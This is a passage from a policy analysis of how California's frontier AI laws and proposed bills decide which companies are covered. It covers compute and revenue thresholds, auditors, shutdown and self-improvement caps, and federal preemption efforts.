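- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

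Under these proposals the state would decide what companies must do, which is separate from deciding which companies are covered. The governor's office applies the baseline standards to "all AI companies" and independent oversight to "powerful AI models", but its summary gives no compute or revenue figure for either. Taken literally, the standards would bind even a two-person start-up that fine-tunes an open model. If legislators think that goes too far, they will have to write a threshold, and someone will have to apply it. The oversight requirement needs a threshold in any case, to define "powerful".

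The shutdown power would let an official, at least in an emergency, order a company to switch off a model and thereby decide that the law covers that company. The company would then have to obey or go to court to argue that it fell outside the law, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general has to bring the case. Support for such a power had been weak until recently. A CSIS comparison of state laws up to June 2026 found that none of the newer frontier AI bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained the "kill switch" that had made SB 1047 so controversial.

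The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and Newsom leaves office in January. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI praised the report and said it included a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's office describes a power to cap it, so the state could set the limit above zero.

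### Whether verifiers and auditors could check a coverage claim

Newsom had already signed two laws on third-party checks of AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organizations. Assembly Bill 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry comes with standards for the auditors' independence and integrity.

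CIO Dive describes the verifiers' job under SB 813 as assessing AI systems and models for compliance with state law. A developer that SB 53 doesn't cover is in compliance with it, so a verifier could in principle examine whether the act applies. This work would be quite different from a safety test, because the verifier would need the same logs and accounts as an attorney general's investigator. An accounting firm with one good engineer might handle it better than a lab of AI evaluators.

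The wording of AB 1405 may also limit its use for this purpose. An earlier text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, defines a "covered audit" as one conducted "pursuant to any state statute". SB 53 does not require an audit, so if a company hired an auditor to confirm that its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations, the work would probably not be a covered audit, and the registry's standards might not apply to it.

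A bigger limitation is that verification is voluntary. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a group that supports the law, says in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that verification gives companies "a credible way to show their system safeguards work as intended". That benefits developers with safeguards to advertise, but a developer that has wrongly decided frontier AI rules don't cover it has less reason to pay for verification.

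Some labs just below a threshold might still find a certificate useful. If a lab's engineers estimate that its model was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a large customer or an investor asks whether SB 53 applies, the lab could answer with a letter from a registered auditor without revealing its logs. It could also show the letter to the attorney general. The two laws make such letters easier to arrange, and a later law could make them compulsory.

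### The bills of December 7

Senators introduced several AI bills on December 7, the first day of the legislature's new session. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring one of them, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act.

Under a California bill described in Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much of their computing power goes to safety work and to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify them. The bill would cap the share of computing power a company could devote to recursive self-improvement and make it wait before using a new model to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI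 with New Oversight Bills* (2026) adds that the office could also require developers to use a set percentage of their computing power to reduce risk.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. A company can compare its own model with SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, but it cannot tell whether it is the fifth or sixth fastest lab without its rivals' figures, which they keep secret. Someone with access to all the figures, most obviously a state office, would have to rank the labs. If the final text keeps this test, companies could no longer determine their own coverage.

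Ranking the labs would require more data than the bill seems to collect. If only the five covered labs report their computing power, the office cannot tell when a sixth overtakes one of them. It would need figures from perhaps ten or fifteen labs to be sure of the top five, so some companies the law doesn't otherwise cover would have to report too.

"Fastest" also needs a definition. Suppose one lab's largest training run grows from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 operations in a year, and a start-up's grows from 10^24 to 10^25. A ranking by growth would put the start-up first, because its compute grew tenfold and the large lab's fivefold, even though the start-up's run used a fiftieth of the compute. A ranking by total compute would avoid that problem but would miss an efficient lab that gets similar results with much less.

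McNerney introduced two other measures. One would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, and the other would require continuous oversight of AI development by the evaluators that SB 813 created. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported a package that also included safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

The Assure Act, which became public the same day, may be McNerney's oversight measure under another name, since the descriptions are similar. It would put outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California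 bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

Early accounts do not specify which companies the Assure Act would add, and the choice greatly affects who has to worry about misclassification. Lowering the revenue threshold to $100 million, as in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, would add labs with some sales but not a well-funded lab with none, such as Safe Superintelligence. Lowering the compute threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations would cover more efficient models, but many more companies would have to estimate their compute.

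An ordinary bill that the legislature passes in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, but a two-thirds vote can make a bill effective immediately. Without such a vote, developers will keep deciding for themselves throughout 2027 whether the law covers them.

### Carnegie, the Department of Technology and Illinois

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 10, describes who should be covered as one of the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. Ziosi and colleagues expect SB 53 to need successors and want the state to build its capacity to evaluate AI, get enough information about serious incidents and respond to recursive self-improvement. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in who is covered, including Cuéllar, who co-led the California working group and is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, who now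 works at the Office of Emergency Services.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie, July 2025) argues that a statute should cover large AI developers as companies, not particular models or uses of them. A legislature could do this with a test based on a company's annual spending on AI research. That would settle several of the disputes about counting compute, because teacher models, failed runs and synthetic data all cost money and so would count. A lab also could not stay outside the law by keeping each model just below 10^26 operations.

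A spending test would cause its own disputes, because the same chips train models at night and serve customers by day, and each company would decide how to divide the cost between the two. Developers that train models cheaply would also avoid coverage more easily. Companies would still apply the test to themselves, but an official could check their spending against audited accounts and cloud invoices, which are easier to obtain than training logs. Dean Ball, who also advised on the November report, has since joined OpenAI, which any plausible test would cover.

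The Department of Technology must make its own recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and it does not appear to have published them by the second week of December. The act requires it to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. The department belongs to the Government Operations Agency, which in November proposed standards for all AI companies, so its first review may have to discuss thresholds even though its parent agency wants rules that reach far beyond them. The timing is still useful because the advice is due just as committees take up the December bills, and legislators still have to write a coverage test for those bills.

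Illinois's law, Senate Bill 315, goes further than California's by requiring outside evaluation, according to CSIS, but apparently not on coverage. New York's first bill included a similar requirement, which the legislature removed after fierce opposition, and a pending Michigan bill has one too. CSIS groups the Illinois law with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which base coverage on training compute and company size, and it describes direct designation of smaller models only for the European Union.

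The Illinois auditors will therefore work in companies that already accept that the law applies to them. An auditor who reads a lab's training logs to check one frontier model may still notice a second model that the lab left out, or uncounted compute from a subsidiary. A lab that does not accept that it is covered in any of the three states would have no auditor.

| Law or proposal | Who decides that a company is covered | On what data | Who can check |
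|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company | Its own compute and revenue | Attorney general, by subpoena |
| Illinois's law | Apparently the company | Its own figures | Auditors, once the company accepts coverage |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No change | Whatever the company gives its verifier | A verifier or auditor the company hires |
| Newsom's recommendations | Nobody, if the standards really bind all AI companies; otherwise open | Open | Independent testers |
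| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Probably a state office | Figures from competing labs | Independent evaluators of monthly reports |
| Assure Act | Open | Open | Auditors inside the company |
| EU AI Act | The company, or the European Commission by designation | Compute above 10^25 operations, or evidence of systemic risk | European Commission |

Nearly every proposal would add someone who can check companies, but mostly only after a company has accepted that the law covers it. Only a ranking by the state or a power like the European Commission's would let an official start with a company that has not said whether it is covered.

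### The case for leaving the decision to companies

A Brookings article describes the narrow thresholds as a way to regulate only the systems that could harm society as a whole without burdening everyone else who works with AI, which is a sensible aim. The same article reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the $500 million line. That worry is more plausible for compute than for revenue, because a lab can stop a training run early without turning away customers.

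When companies apply a fixed threshold themselves, they know their duties before they start training. A ranking could bring a company under the law because a competitor slowed down, and a lab ranked fifth in March and sixth in June would have to build a compliance team for one quarter. With a fixed threshold, the state also doesn't have to collect secret figures on every lab's computing power, which thieves and foreign governments would like to have.

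A state that wanted to designate companies would need people who can read training logs and argue about them in court. Hochul announced the New York office's first full-time employee only in September. Even California's Air Resources Board, which has far more staff, had to warn of mistakes in its list for the climate laws. A company missing from an official list of frontier developers might reasonably assume that the law did not apply to it.

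Supporters of the present system can also point out that, by late 2026, every developer that exceeded both thresholds according to published estimates had published some safety document. A designation power would therefore mostly have confirmed what the companies had already accepted. This is the best argument for leaving the system alone, but it covers only models that outsiders know about and can estimate, while a designation power would be meant for companies that are less visible or less honest.

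AEI's argument for transparency over detailed rules supports modest duties, but it does not settle who should decide which companies those duties cover. A legislature could keep SB 53's light requirements and still require companies near the threshold to report their figures, or allow an official to decide doubtful cases.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

A federal law could replace all of these tests. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it, according to CSIS. That November, the moratorium's supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill. California Attorney General Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general in opposing it (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In a separate letter, he told Congress that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not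 a ceiling". Congress left the provision out of the bill.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws that created a litigation task force and outlined limits on federal money for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. Congress has not enacted such a law, and SB 53 remains in force.

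The administration's June 2026 framework gives the government access to new models before release, but only from companies that choose to take part, so developers have even more freedom to decide their own coverage than under SB 53. On June 12, however, the government also used an export control directive to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Officials chose the models, so no company had to apply a threshold.

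Wider state coverage would probably intensify the conflict with the administration. Brookings points out that California's law is already close to a national standard, because most large AI companies operate there and are unlikely to run different safety practices in each state. A law that halted training runs or capped research would give the administration much stronger grounds to object than one that requires a few companies to publish documents. Newsom asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum for national rules. Bonta said on December 7 that he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass anything like Becker's bill.
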